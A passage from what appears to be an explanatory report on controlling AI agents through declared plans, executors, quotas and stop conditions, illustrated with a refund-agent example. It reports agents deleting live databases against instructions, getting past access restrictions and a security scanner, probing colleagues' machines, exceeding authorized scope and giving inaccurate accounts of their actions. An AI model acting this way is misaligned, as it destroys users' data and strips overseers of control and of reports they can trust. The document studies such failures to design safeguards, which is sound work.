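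The same researchers found that false information on a screen can still steer an agent into the wrong branch of a correct plan, which they call "branch steering". The extra checks they tried didn't reliably prevent it. A reviewer should therefore ask what would happen if the agent took each branch by mistake. In the refund plan, wrongly setting an account aside only delays a payment. A branch that skipped the duplicate check for "urgent" customers would be much more dangerous.

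### Whether planning first improves the work

A plan is useful to a reviewer, but there is only weak evidence that it also improves the agent's work. Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) describes a small test by a company that sells security software. Three coding models each built the same document-sharing application twice, once directly from the prompt and once in a mode that makes a plan first. The test found no meaningful link between planning and safer code. All six applications let any logged-in user open other people's documents. The prompt hadn't specified that documents were private, and the planning sessions included questions about software frameworks but none about access.

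With only one run per model and mode, chance could explain many of the differences. The measures also gave conflicting results. With planning, the number of source-code warnings from Datadog's own scanner fell from 29 to 2 for one model, Composer 2.5. But the tester judged the planned version the least secure of the six after an AI code review found a flaw that could let an attacker pose as an administrator. The reviewing model, Sonnet 5, was one of the three models being tested.

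The tester also accepted the recommended or first option whenever a model offered a choice, so the experiment doesn't show what a critical reader could have added. A plan with fields would at least have had one for the precondition for opening a document. If that field had been empty, a reviewer might have asked who was allowed to open the document.

Foerster and colleagues provide some evidence that the content of a plan matters. With a generic planning prompt, their system solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. It solved 35 when the prompt told the planner to observe the screen and check a predicted condition before each action. The new prompt also included advice on routine problems such as cookie banners, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement. Planning first still didn't beat working step by step. Across 339 tasks, the small model in the test solved 60 without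 an upfront plan, and 51 on the first attempt with one.

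## Whether agents keep to their plans and limits

An approved plan protects the refund company only if the agent follows it. When the plan is just text in the model's prompt, agents often skip steps or do them out of order, especially if the plan is long. A separate program can force the agent to follow the plan, but the company then needs a way to change the plan when something unexpected happens.

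### How often agents keep the declared order

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three language models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, Mind2Web and WebArena contain tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified asks for repairs to real software. Each model worked under three conditions:

- **No plan.** The model chose one action at a time.
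- **Plan in the prompt.** The model wrote a plan and then worked in the same loop, with nothing to make it follow the plan.
- **Plan with an executor.** The model chose a type of plan, and a program built for that type controlled the order of work.

For the runs with a plan in the prompt, a rule-based program called a verifier compared the plan with the agent's actions. It dropped any text in the plan that didn't describe an action, then looked for an action that matched the purpose and target of each remaining step. A run passed only if every step the verifier could score had a match, in the declared order. The table shows the share of runs that passed, averaged over three repetitions.

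| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three benchmarks, which doesn't fit the 12.1 percent in its table. The WebArena row is also doubtful, because the text gives 65.6 to 69.1 percent for the same measure.

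Agents were much worse at following longer plans. On ALFWorld, they kept the steps in order in 36.5 to 49.6 percent of runs when the plan had four or five steps, and in 4.8 to 21.4 percent when it had six or seven. With eight to ten steps, no model got above 1.2 percent. Some decline is inevitable, since one missed step fails the whole run. If an agent were equally likely to follow each step, doubling the length of a plan would square the share of runs that pass, giving about 13 to 25 percent for eight to ten steps. The results are far lower, although some of those groups contain few runs. A limit of 24 actions per run may also have cut off some of the longer plans.

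Some of the failed runs were allowed to depart from their plans. The models often declared a "sequential" plan, which can change after each result, but the verifier still checked the runs against the original steps. A "predefined" plan can't change, so it is a fairer test. On Mind2Web and SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 followed the planned order of steps in only 26 to 30 percent of the runs for which they had declared predefined plans.

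The verifier's individual verdicts are not very reliable. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the verifier's agreement with each of them was similar (0.31 and 0.34). This suggests that the plans were often too vague to settle whether an agent had followed them. Compliance is much easier to judge when a plan lists exact accounts and amounts.

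### Actions that nobody planned

The verifier permits extra actions between the planned ones. In one example, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited a second countertop before it found the mug, but the extra visit doesn't count against it. That is reasonable for household chores, but a refund agent could pay all 180 customers in the right order, pay ten strangers in between, and still pass. These percentages don't measure unplanned actions, which matter most for safety.

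Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, come somewhat closer. They analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four models and eight versions of its instructions. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers scored whether each run included every phase and whether the phases first appeared in the right order. A third score, which they call fidelity, falls when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan:

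fidelity = planned kinds of work ÷ all kinds of work, planned or observed

The refund plan has three kinds of work (reading, refunding and emailing). If the agent also issued vouchers, its fidelity would be 3/4, whether it issued one voucher or a thousand. A refund to somebody who isn't on the list wouldn't lower its fidelity, because refunding is in the plan. For payments, a company needs a stricter measure, such as the number of calls that use a tool, account or amount outside the plan, where even one such call is a breach.

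Models also tended to fall back on habits from their training. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote the reproduction test anyway. Devstral-small's fidelity was only about 0.55, which means a typical run included two or three kinds of work that weren't in the plan. When the plan put the test after the patch, Devstral-small usually still wrote it first.

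Departing from the plan wasn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. It followed the plan no more closely in successful runs than in failed ones, while Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed it significantly more closely when they succeeded. Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then spend the run trying to pass it. A coding agent that skips a test can still produce a good patch, which somebody can check before using it, but a refund agent that skips the check for an earlier refund may pay a customer twice.

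One simple remedy is to remind the model of the plan. When the harness repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, and DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. This supports the researchers' suspicion that a plan loses influence as the history grows. A reminder is still soft enforcement, though, because the model can ignore it.

### When agents have acted against instructions

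None of the models in these two studies is among the strongest available in late 2026. A stronger model may be better at keeping track of a long plan, but it may also be better at finding ways to do things its user has forbidden.

In an early and well-known case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. By his account, it then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which is a form of hard enforcement.

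OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more complicated case at the company. OpenAI had a new model, built to work alone for long periods, attempt a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour getting past restrictions that should have blocked outside access and then posting the result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

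The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, so it hadn't simply forgotten. A refund agent could face a similar conflict if the company's service manual recommended a $10 voucher with every apology and the approved plan didn't include one. The declaration should therefore state that the plan overrides anything the agent reads during the run. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request but couldn't fully undo the incident, because other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

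In another run, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. It paused access to the new model, trained it to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it for the user to examine. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring other machines without a good reason. It tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

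These are selected incidents, and OpenAI doesn't report how often such behavior occurs. But the problem also affected a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On September 28, the company said it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". A Greek report, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, says the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when doing so might have been unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between a model that stays within its limits and one that gives up lazily at the first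 obstacle.

In some tests the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. An agent's statement that it followed the plan is therefore poor evidence, and the refund company should check the plan against a log of tool calls that the harness writes and the agent can't edit.

### How an executor enforces a plan

An executor in the refund run would be a program between the model and the tools. It would hold the approved plan and release one step at a time:

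1. The executor marks all 180 accounts as "listed" and assigns 45 to each worker.
2. It gives a worker one step, such as refunding the later charge on a particular account.
3. The model replies with a tool call. The executor compares the tool, account and amount with the plan, and tests the precondition against current records.
4. If everything matches, the executor makes the payment and marks the account "refunded". Only then does it release the email step.
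5. If anything differs, the executor refuses the call, logs it and tells the model why.

A second refund to the same account fails at step 3 because the account is no longer "listed". A payment to a 181st customer also fails there. The executor will reject every voucher the model proposes because the plan has no voucher tool.

This works only if the executor is the agent's only route to the billing system. If the workers also had a general command line and the billing password, they could make payments without going through the executor. Only the executor should therefore have the password.

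An executor this strict leaves the model almost nothing to decide. If a step needs judgment, the plan could, for example, let the model read a customer's emails and choose between "refund" and "set aside", while the executor blocks every other action. When nobody can list the permitted actions in advance, a monitor like OpenAI's may be more practical, although it can miss actions that a fixed list would block.

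### Whether enforcement improves the results

The executors that Oota and colleagues built control which step the model works on, but the study didn't test whether they would block a forbidden action. It did measure how many tasks the agents completed. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% |
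| Executor: fixed plan | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Executor: plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Executor: task divided into subgoals | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Executor: several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Executor: type chosen by the model | 72.1% | 41.5% |

In the paper's main comparison, the best executor raised success over a plan in the prompt from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The 92 percent comes from an executor that tries up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the best result. Extra attempts alone don't explain its lead, because three runs without a plan, judged the same way, reached only 52.6 percent. But a refund company can't use this method on real accounts, since it can't reset customers' cards between attempts.

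The fixed-plan executor is the closest to an approved refund plan, and it improved DeepSeek-V4's results by much less, 7.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench gain was well within the variation between repetitions. Gemma-4-26B, the weakest model, gained far more from a fixed plan, rising from 15.3 to 51.5 percent on ALFWorld. Even so, the main reason to use a strict executor in the refund run is the payments it prevents.

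An agent can also follow its plan in order without finishing it. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its fixed plan within the allowed number of actions in only 58.7 percent of runs. With all three models, the executor that revised its plan after each step completed 100 percent of its planned steps but solved only 55 to 66 percent of the tasks. The perfect completion rate means little, because an agent that can rewrite its plan at any time can always make the plan match what it is doing.

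### Changing an approved plan

The refund company needs a rule for amendments that allows useful changes without letting the agent approve its own. A simple test is whether the change would permit anything the current plan and quotas forbid.

Under this test, workers can change the order in which they handle the accounts, or repeat a failed lookup, without approval. They can also retry a failed refund if the executor rechecks the precondition and counts the extra model call, but the email still has to come after the refund. Workers can set an account aside without approval too, though the executor should report it so that the customer isn't forgotten.

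A person should approve any new tool, new target, higher quota or removed precondition. Removing a precondition can be as dangerous as adding a tool.

Suppose that halfway through the run, after 90 refunds totaling $2,700, a worker finds a note in the billing records. It lists 15 more customers whom the system charged twice, at $30 each. The agent proposes to read their accounts, refund those that meet the precondition and email them. It also asks for 20 more model calls. A program compares the two versions of the plan:

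| | Approved | Proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | Lookup, refund, email | The same | No change |
| **Accounts** | 180 | 195 | **15 new targets, needs approval** |
| **Expected total** | $5,400 | $5,850 | Within the $6,000 ceiling |
| **Number of refunds** | 180 | 195 | Within the ceiling of 200 |
| **Expected model calls** | 368 | 400 | No calls left for retries |
| **Ceiling on model calls** | 400 | 420 | **Higher quota, needs approval** |
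| **Order** | As listed | New accounts last | May pass |

Of the 32 extra calls, one is for the proposal, one reads the new accounts, and 30 are for the refunds and emails. Only the comparison of accounts shows that the agent would pay people nobody has approved.

The reviewer should see all 15 names and the source of the list. The note could be wrong, or someone could have planted it, so the reviewer should check the charges separately. Meanwhile, the workers can continue with the original 180 accounts. If the reviewer rejects the amendment, the old plan remains in force.

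The program should build the comparison from the plans themselves, because an agent's summary could leave out a change. It should compare each proposal with both the first approved plan and the latest one. Otherwise, several small amendments could add up to a job that no reviewer would have approved at the start.

The counters must also carry over. With $2,700 already paid, the amended plan has $3,300 left under the $6,000 ceiling. If approving the amendment reset the counter to zero, the agent could pay out another $6,000, for a total of $8,700.

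## Quotas on money, calls, time and changes

The refund company's quotas protect it only if they cover every quantity that can cause harm, and if the four workers can't spend faster than the counter records. Limits on money and model calls are obvious but insufficient, because an agent can do its worst damage with one inexpensive call. Several agents sharing a budget can also exceed it, even when each checks the total first.

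### Why a limit on cost misses some harm

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an April 27 entry in a register of AI incidents. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, founder Jeremy Crane said that a single call deleted the database and the backups stored with it, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. It used an access token it had found, which the company hadn't realized would permit a deletion. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Some of the details come from the agent's own account of its actions,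 so they may be wrong.

A deletion like this uses very few tokens, so a budget of $5 wouldn't have prevented it. Neither would a limit of ten calls or one minute. The company needed a limit on what a call could change. For ordinary records, a database can make a deletion provisionally, count the rows it affects, and cancel it if there are more than, say, ten. Most agents should have a quota of zero for deleting whole databases or their backups.

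*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens it uses to reason, from its external budget, the resources its actions commit in the world. In the paper's simulated warehouse, an agent buys stock for 24 weeks under three external budgets: dollars, weeks and storage space. These budgets affect each other, since extra stock can raise sales but also fills the warehouse.

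A declaration should have an external quota for each kind of harm that the agent's tools can do. The refund agent's declaration has none for the email tool. The refund tool has three ceilings (on the total, the size and the number of payments), and the lookup tool needs none because it changes nothing. The limit of 400 model calls is little help with email because one message can go to thousands of addresses. An executor that enforces the plan would block such a message. Without that executor, the company could limit the email tool to 180 messages with one recipient each.

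### Rate limits, totals, ceilings and alerts

Companies use four kinds of control, and each misses something:

| Control | Example for the refund run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate limit** | 100 refunds an hour | A fault that lasts. Over a 48-hour weekend, the agent could issue 4,800 refunds, or $144,000 at $30 each |
| **Cumulative quota** | $6,000 in total | A wrong payment that fits within the total |
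| **Per-action ceiling** | $60 for any one refund | A large number of small payments |
| **Alert** | A message to a manager at $4,800 | Everything that happens before the manager responds |

Rate limits are common on services that sell access to language models, but they are poorly suited to long agent runs. SC Media, a security news site, quotes an example from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. An agent's history grows with every turn, so the price of a turn can rise from about $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the price rises steadily, the whole session costs about $25. Many such sessions can cost hundreds of dollars in total, and capping that total requires a cumulative quota because no single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit.

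An alert is more useful when it covers every quota at once. Ye and Tan propose a single measure, the largest fraction of any limit that the run has used. Suppose the refund run has paid 120 customers after 105 minutes. It has used 60 percent of its money and its refunds, 61 percent of its model calls and 87.5 percent of its time, so the measure is 87.5 percent. At this pace, the run will reach only about 137 of the 180 customers before its time expires. An alert set at 80 percent would have gone out nine minutes earlier, giving the manager a chance to plan for the rest.

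### How often agents run up large bills

OWASP calls uncontrolled use of resources "unbounded consumption". In its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, it moved this risk from tenth place to sixth.

Forcepoint, a company that sells security software, simulated an attack in which a research agent consulted a source that the attacker had filled with an endless supply of "related topics". With no budget or depth limit, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a "circuit breaker" that halts a run when its tasks multiply too fast, it made one call, for $0.02. These figures are weak evidence about real losses, because Forcepoint chose both the 500-call cap and the price per call for the demonstration, and it told SC Media that it hadn't seen this attack in practice. A breaker that stops the agent after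 one call also prevents most of the research. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* notes that a badly configured system can produce the same kind of bill without an attacker.

Ye and Tan open their paper with a much larger loss. Two agents in a team of four asked each other for clarification for eleven days, and the company received a bill for $47,000. The story is widely repeated. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to a Medium post that the site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025, and RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* attributes it to an engineer named Teja Kusireddy. It may well be true, but all versions of the anecdote seem to rest on his account, with no independent confirmation of the bill.

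Smaller losses are better documented. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 overruns that users had reported on the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects. The largest loss was about $2,150. In another case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Khan's wider collection also includes requests for budget features, and its most common pattern was agents stuck retrying a failed step. Khan searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the catalog shows that overruns recur across many projects but not what share of agents have them.

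### How Agent Contracts handles budgets

Ye and Tan's contracts, introduced in the first section, set a separate limit on each resource, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5.00 of outside costs.

The contract ends as soon as the agent uses up any one of these budgets. An agent that has made its 50 calls must stop even if it has 90,000 tokens left, because a surplus in one budget can't make up for a shortage in another. This rule makes sense for the refund run, where unused model calls are no reason to pay out more money.

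Success criteria, by contrast, each have a weight, and the agent fulfills the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least a set threshold. The company could give "all refunds issued" a weight of 0.7 and "all emails sent" a weight of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the run would count as a success if the agent issued all the refunds but sent no emails, while a threshold of 1 would require it to meet both criteria.

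When an agent delegates work, it drafts a smaller contract for each sub-agent. The sub-agents' budgets must add up to no more than the parent's budget:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. They suggest holding 10 to 15 percent in reserve and dividing the rest equally, in proportion to expected work, or by negotiation. When a sub-agent finishes, whatever it didn't use returns to a shared pool.

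With a 10 percent reserve, the refund run would hold back $600 and give each of the four workers $1,350, enough for exactly 45 refunds at the average of $30. A worker whose customers are owed $1,450 would need another $100 from the reserve. The same split gives each worker 90 model calls. The plan allows for 92, so each worker would need two more from the reserve of 40.

A quota limits an agent only if the agent can't raise it for itself or its helpers, so it has to apply at every level. If a worker with $1,350 starts two helpers, it must divide that money between them and can't give each a new budget.

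### How workers overspend a shared budget

Instead of dividing the money, the four workers can all draw on one total. Even if each worker checks before every refund that recorded spending is still below $6,000, together they can exceed that ceiling by paying at the same time.

Suppose that *k* workers share a budget *b*, that no action costs more than *m*, and that a worker records the cost of an action when it finishes. Consider the last action that passes the check. At that moment, recorded spending is below *b*. The only other spending comes from actions already under way, including the one that just passed. Each worker has at most one of these, so together they cost at most *km*. No action starts afterwards, which gives

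total < b + km

For the refund run, this is $6,000 + 4 × $60 = $6,240. If the recorded total is $5,990 and all four workers check it at the same time, each can pay $60, which brings the total to $6,230.

The bound depends on how many actions can happen at once, which may be more than the number of workers because some models can make several tool calls in one reply. If each of the four workers could have five refunds in progress, *k* would be 20 and the bound would rise to $7,200.

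A stricter check tests whether recorded spending plus the next payment stays within $6,000. This is enough for a single worker making one payment at a time. But if four workers each check a $60 payment while recorded spending is $5,940, all four payments can pass, bringing the total to $6,180.

To close the gap, the counter has to set the money aside before the payment goes out:

1. A worker asks the counter to reserve $60.
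2. In one indivisible step, the counter checks that money spent, money reserved and the new $60 come to no more than $6,000, and adds the reservation. No other worker can act between the check and the addition.
3. The worker makes the payment, which might be $30.
4. The counter replaces the $60 reservation with the $30 actually spent.

If the payment tool doesn't reply, the counter should keep the reservation until somebody knows whether the money left. The table compares the methods.

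| How the workers check the limit | Highest possible total |
|---|---|
| Recorded spending is below $6,000 | just under $6,240 |
| Recorded spending plus the next payment is at most $6,000 | $6,180 |
| Reserve the money first | $6,000 |
| Give each worker $1,500, and have it check its own next payment | $6,000 |

An overshoot of $240 is minor here, but the possible overshoot grows with the size of the largest action. If the company allowed refunds of up to $2,000, the simplest check could allow almost $14,000 in refunds under a $6,000 ceiling.

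### Tests of reservation

Khan demonstrated the problem using model calls. Three workers shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. The workers checked the budget before calling and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three calls went ahead, for a total of 69 units. When Khan added a lock and a reservation, no trial exceeded the budget. He set the model to give nearly identical answers, so the trials show how the fault works but not how often it happens in practice.

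The safe version was also more restrictive. It reserved 31 units per call, which left too little for a second reservation, so only one of the three calls went ahead. Dividing the budget equally allowed no calls, because each worker's share of 20 units was less than the 31 it had to reserve. With a budget of 100, each share was large enough, and all three calls went ahead, using the same total of 69 units.

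Refunds largely avoid this difficulty because the plan fixes each amount in advance, so a worker can reserve exactly $30 for a $30 refund. Nobody knows the price of a model call in advance, so Khan's standard method reserves four to six times the actual cost. In one test with a budget of $0.05, it allowed 22 of 40 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total. By my arithmetic, the remaining $0.0096 would have covered about five more tasks at the average cost, but each task required a reservation of roughly one cent.

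Reservation is still safer than the usual alternatives. Khan tested five common controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent cap. All five let the agent exceed the cap in every one of 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps but not the cost of each one. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call. Khan's own system, which reserves money first, never exceeded the cap. It is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that would let two workers spend the same budget. For a single agent, though, a four-line Python counter did just as well.

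### Why nobody knows a model call's cost in advance

A provider charges for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Before a call, a harness can count or estimate the input tokens, but the number of output tokens depends on the length of the reply. Ye and Tan note that even services that send a reply piece by piece generally give the full count only at the end. A budget can therefore block the next call, but it can't stop an expensive one partway through. This is why the session in Avilla's test, described in the first section, cost twelve cents under a ten-cent cap.

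A harness can come closer to enforcing a hard limit by setting the maximum length of each reply. A call can then cost at most the price of its input plus the price of a reply of that length, and the harness can reserve this amount. But the provider cuts off any longer reply, perhaps in the middle of a tool call. According to Khan, the maximum also does not cover the hidden reasoning that some models produce and providers bill for, so a company should check how its provider counts those tokens.

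Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs for its users, meters them as they run. Each basic operation has a price in "gas", and the sender of a transaction sets the maximum amount of gas it can use. The system deducts the price before it performs each operation, so a program can't exceed its limit. If too little gas remains, the system halts the program and reverses its changes, but the sender still pays for the gas.

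Agents lack both of these protections. The cost of a model call is usually known only after the harness has paid for it, and the harness can't reverse an email or reliably recover a refund. Ye and Tan want providers to let customers reserve tokens and interrupt a reply while keeping the part already written. That would make token budgets more like gas.

### What the Agent Contracts experiments measured

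Ye and Tan's main experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The pair attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without:

| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| **Token budget** | 50,000 | None |
| **Maximum rounds** | 3 | 6 |
| **Prompts mention the budget** | Yes | No |
| **Average tokens used** | 3,461 | 34,606 |
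| **Problems solved** | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contract runs used 90 percent fewer tokens, but they also had different prompts and a lower cap on rounds, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the token budget. The paper's figures imply that the budget never stopped a run. The variance of token use in the contract runs was 10.1 million, and a single run of 50,000 tokens among the 70 would have raised it to at least 30 million. The saving must have come from the prompts, the lower cap on rounds, or both.

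The contract runs also solved fewer problems, 37 against 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. A rough calculation from their p-value gives a range from about 16 percentage points worse to 2 points better. A company might accept a small loss for a 90 percent saving but would probably want to know about a loss of 16 points.

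A second experiment tested budgets for sub-agents. Three agents researched, analyzed and reported on 50 topics under a combined budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law, which means only that the budgets assigned to the agents never added up to more than the total. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness halted it, presumably because the harness counted a call's tokens only after the call had finished. If the other agents had used all of the remaining 60,000, the team would have reached 116,000. The halt is some evidence that hard enforcement works between calls, but a 40 percent overshoot would be serious if the budget were in dollars.

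A third experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles with different amounts of time and reasoning. The model solved 86 percent with a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning, and 70 percent with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning. Under the shorter limit, it failed 15 puzzles and ran out of time on 13. If every timeout counted as a failure, timeouts account for 13 of the 15 failures, so a quota set too tightly can be the main reason an agent fails.

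### Telling the agent its budget

Hard limits interrupt work less often if an agent can pace itself, and there is some evidence that models respond to a stated budget. Ye and Tan describe TALE, which puts a token budget in the prompt for a reasoning problem. It reduced token use by 68 percent while accuracy fell by less than 5 percent. But models often exceeded the budget when it was tight, which is when a company most needs them to stay within it. Ye and Tan also cite work on tool-call budgets in which a larger budget alone didn't improve an agent's results, but making the agent aware of its budget helped it use the extra calls well.

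In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of stating a limit from the effect of enforcing it. An open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, tried to repair 136 short programs, four times under each of five conditions. The limit was 1,532 tokens. One condition replaced the statement of the budget with an unrelated remark that the task was part of a batch, to test whether any extra sentence would change the results.

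| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Limit enforced, model not told | 53.5% | 630 |
| Limit enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

When the limit was stated only in the prompt, the model used six times the allowed number of tokens. Enforcing the limit brought average use far below it, but the share of programs the model repaired fell by 20 percentage points. Telling the model about the enforced limit seemed to help slightly less than adding an unrelated sentence. Showing it a countdown of its remaining tokens made no clear difference.

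These were short repairs by a fairly small model, and a stronger agent on a long task might make better use of the information. Nabi and colleagues also suggest that an agent could follow a limit on actions more easily than a limit on tokens, because it can count its actions. That might explain why the work on tool calls gave a better result.

In the same study, the model repaired more programs when the quota allowed more attempts. On a smaller set of 18 programs, it repaired 63.0 percent when the limit allowed about one attempt, 70.8 percent with two and 82.4 percent with four. But a higher limit doesn't always lead to success. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to build a cheap substitute for a language model's own abilities. Many ran out, and when the researchers let them continue, some improved substantially but most still fell short of the model they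 were trying to match.

This is a reason for the refund company to set the two kinds of quota differently. It can allow plenty of model calls, since a wasted call probably costs a few cents and a run that stops early leaves customers waiting. It can keep the limits on refunds tight because the plan already fixes how many there should be and how much they should cost.

The company shouldn't let the agent choose its own budget. Lin and colleagues asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate at each step how much more they would need to finish a task. Across four kinds of task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. Models that were good at the tasks weren't reliably good at estimating. On runs that eventually failed, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60 percent of the budget, and their warnings came mainly in the last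 fifth of the run.

Although these warnings came late, ending a run as soon as the model classified its task as impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens on failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs could have succeeded.

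## Conditions that end a run

Most runs should end because the work is done. Others should end because the agent is stuck or locked out of a system it needs, such as billing, or because an employee has noticed a mistake. The company needs a test for each of these conditions, and something other than the agent should apply it. A spent quota can also end a run, but it usually means something has gone wrong or somebody set the quota too low.

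### Six kinds of stop condition

A stop condition can fail by ending a run that should have continued (a false stop) or by letting a run continue when it should have ended (a missed stop). The table gives typical examples from the refund run.

| Kind | Test | Who applies it | False stop | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified success** | The records show one refund and one email for every listed account | A program reading records that the agent can't edit | The test counts refunds but forgets emails | One customer's card has expired, so the test never comes true |
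| **Step cap** | The run has made 400 model calls | A counter in the harness | The job really needs 420 | One model reply contains 50 tool calls |
| **Spent quota** | The next refund would take the total above $6,000 | A counter in the refund tool | Refunds average $35, so 180 of them cost $6,300 | The harm is in emails, which the quota doesn't count |
| **No progress** | No account has changed state in the last 20 model calls | The harness | The billing system is slow for a few minutes | One worker is stuck while the other three carry on |
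| **Unrecoverable error** | The billing system rejects the password | The harness, from the error code | A brief outage looks permanent | A permanent error looks temporary, so the agent keeps trying |
| **Outside cancellation** | A manager presses "stop" | The harness, before each action | The manager misreads a normal run | The signal reaches only one of the four workers |

A strong bound is a stop condition, such as a counter or a timeout, that takes effect whatever the model outputs. A success test isn't a strong bound, because an agent that never succeeds never triggers it. Every run therefore needs at least one strong bound in addition to any success test.

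Cancellation reliably limits a run only if a person can use it at any moment. AG2, a framework descended from Microsoft's AutoGen, lists seven ways a conversation between agents can end, one of which is a person replying "exit" when prompted. That doesn't help a manager who sees a mistake while the agent isn't asking for input.

### Why "the model says it is finished" is a weak condition

Many agent loops treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the job. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, the run ends when the model produces text of the type the developer asked for and calls no tools, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. Suppose a refund worker has 45 customers to refund and writes, "I have refunded 20 customers. Shall I continue?" The run ends with 25 customers still waiting. The developer could require a structured answer with a field for the number of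 refunds, but the model would fill in that field too, so the number could be wrong.

A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, has the same weakness. Its program won't start until the user has written one sentence describing what "done" looks like, but it only puts that sentence in the model's prompt and never tests whether it has come true. When the model ends its turn, the program reports success. The tutorial has a person compare the output with the sentence before any other system receives it, which works for a written report, but a refund agent would already have paid the customers by then.

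Searching the model's text for a keyword is an unreliable way to end a run. In a code sample from Microsoft, a copywriting agent and a reviewing agent stop once the reviewer's latest message contains "approve", so "I can't approve this yet" would also stop them.

### Checking success independently

For the refund run, a program can test three things in the payment records and the email log:

1. Each of the 180 accounts either has exactly one refund, equal to the later charge, or is on the list of accounts set aside for a person.
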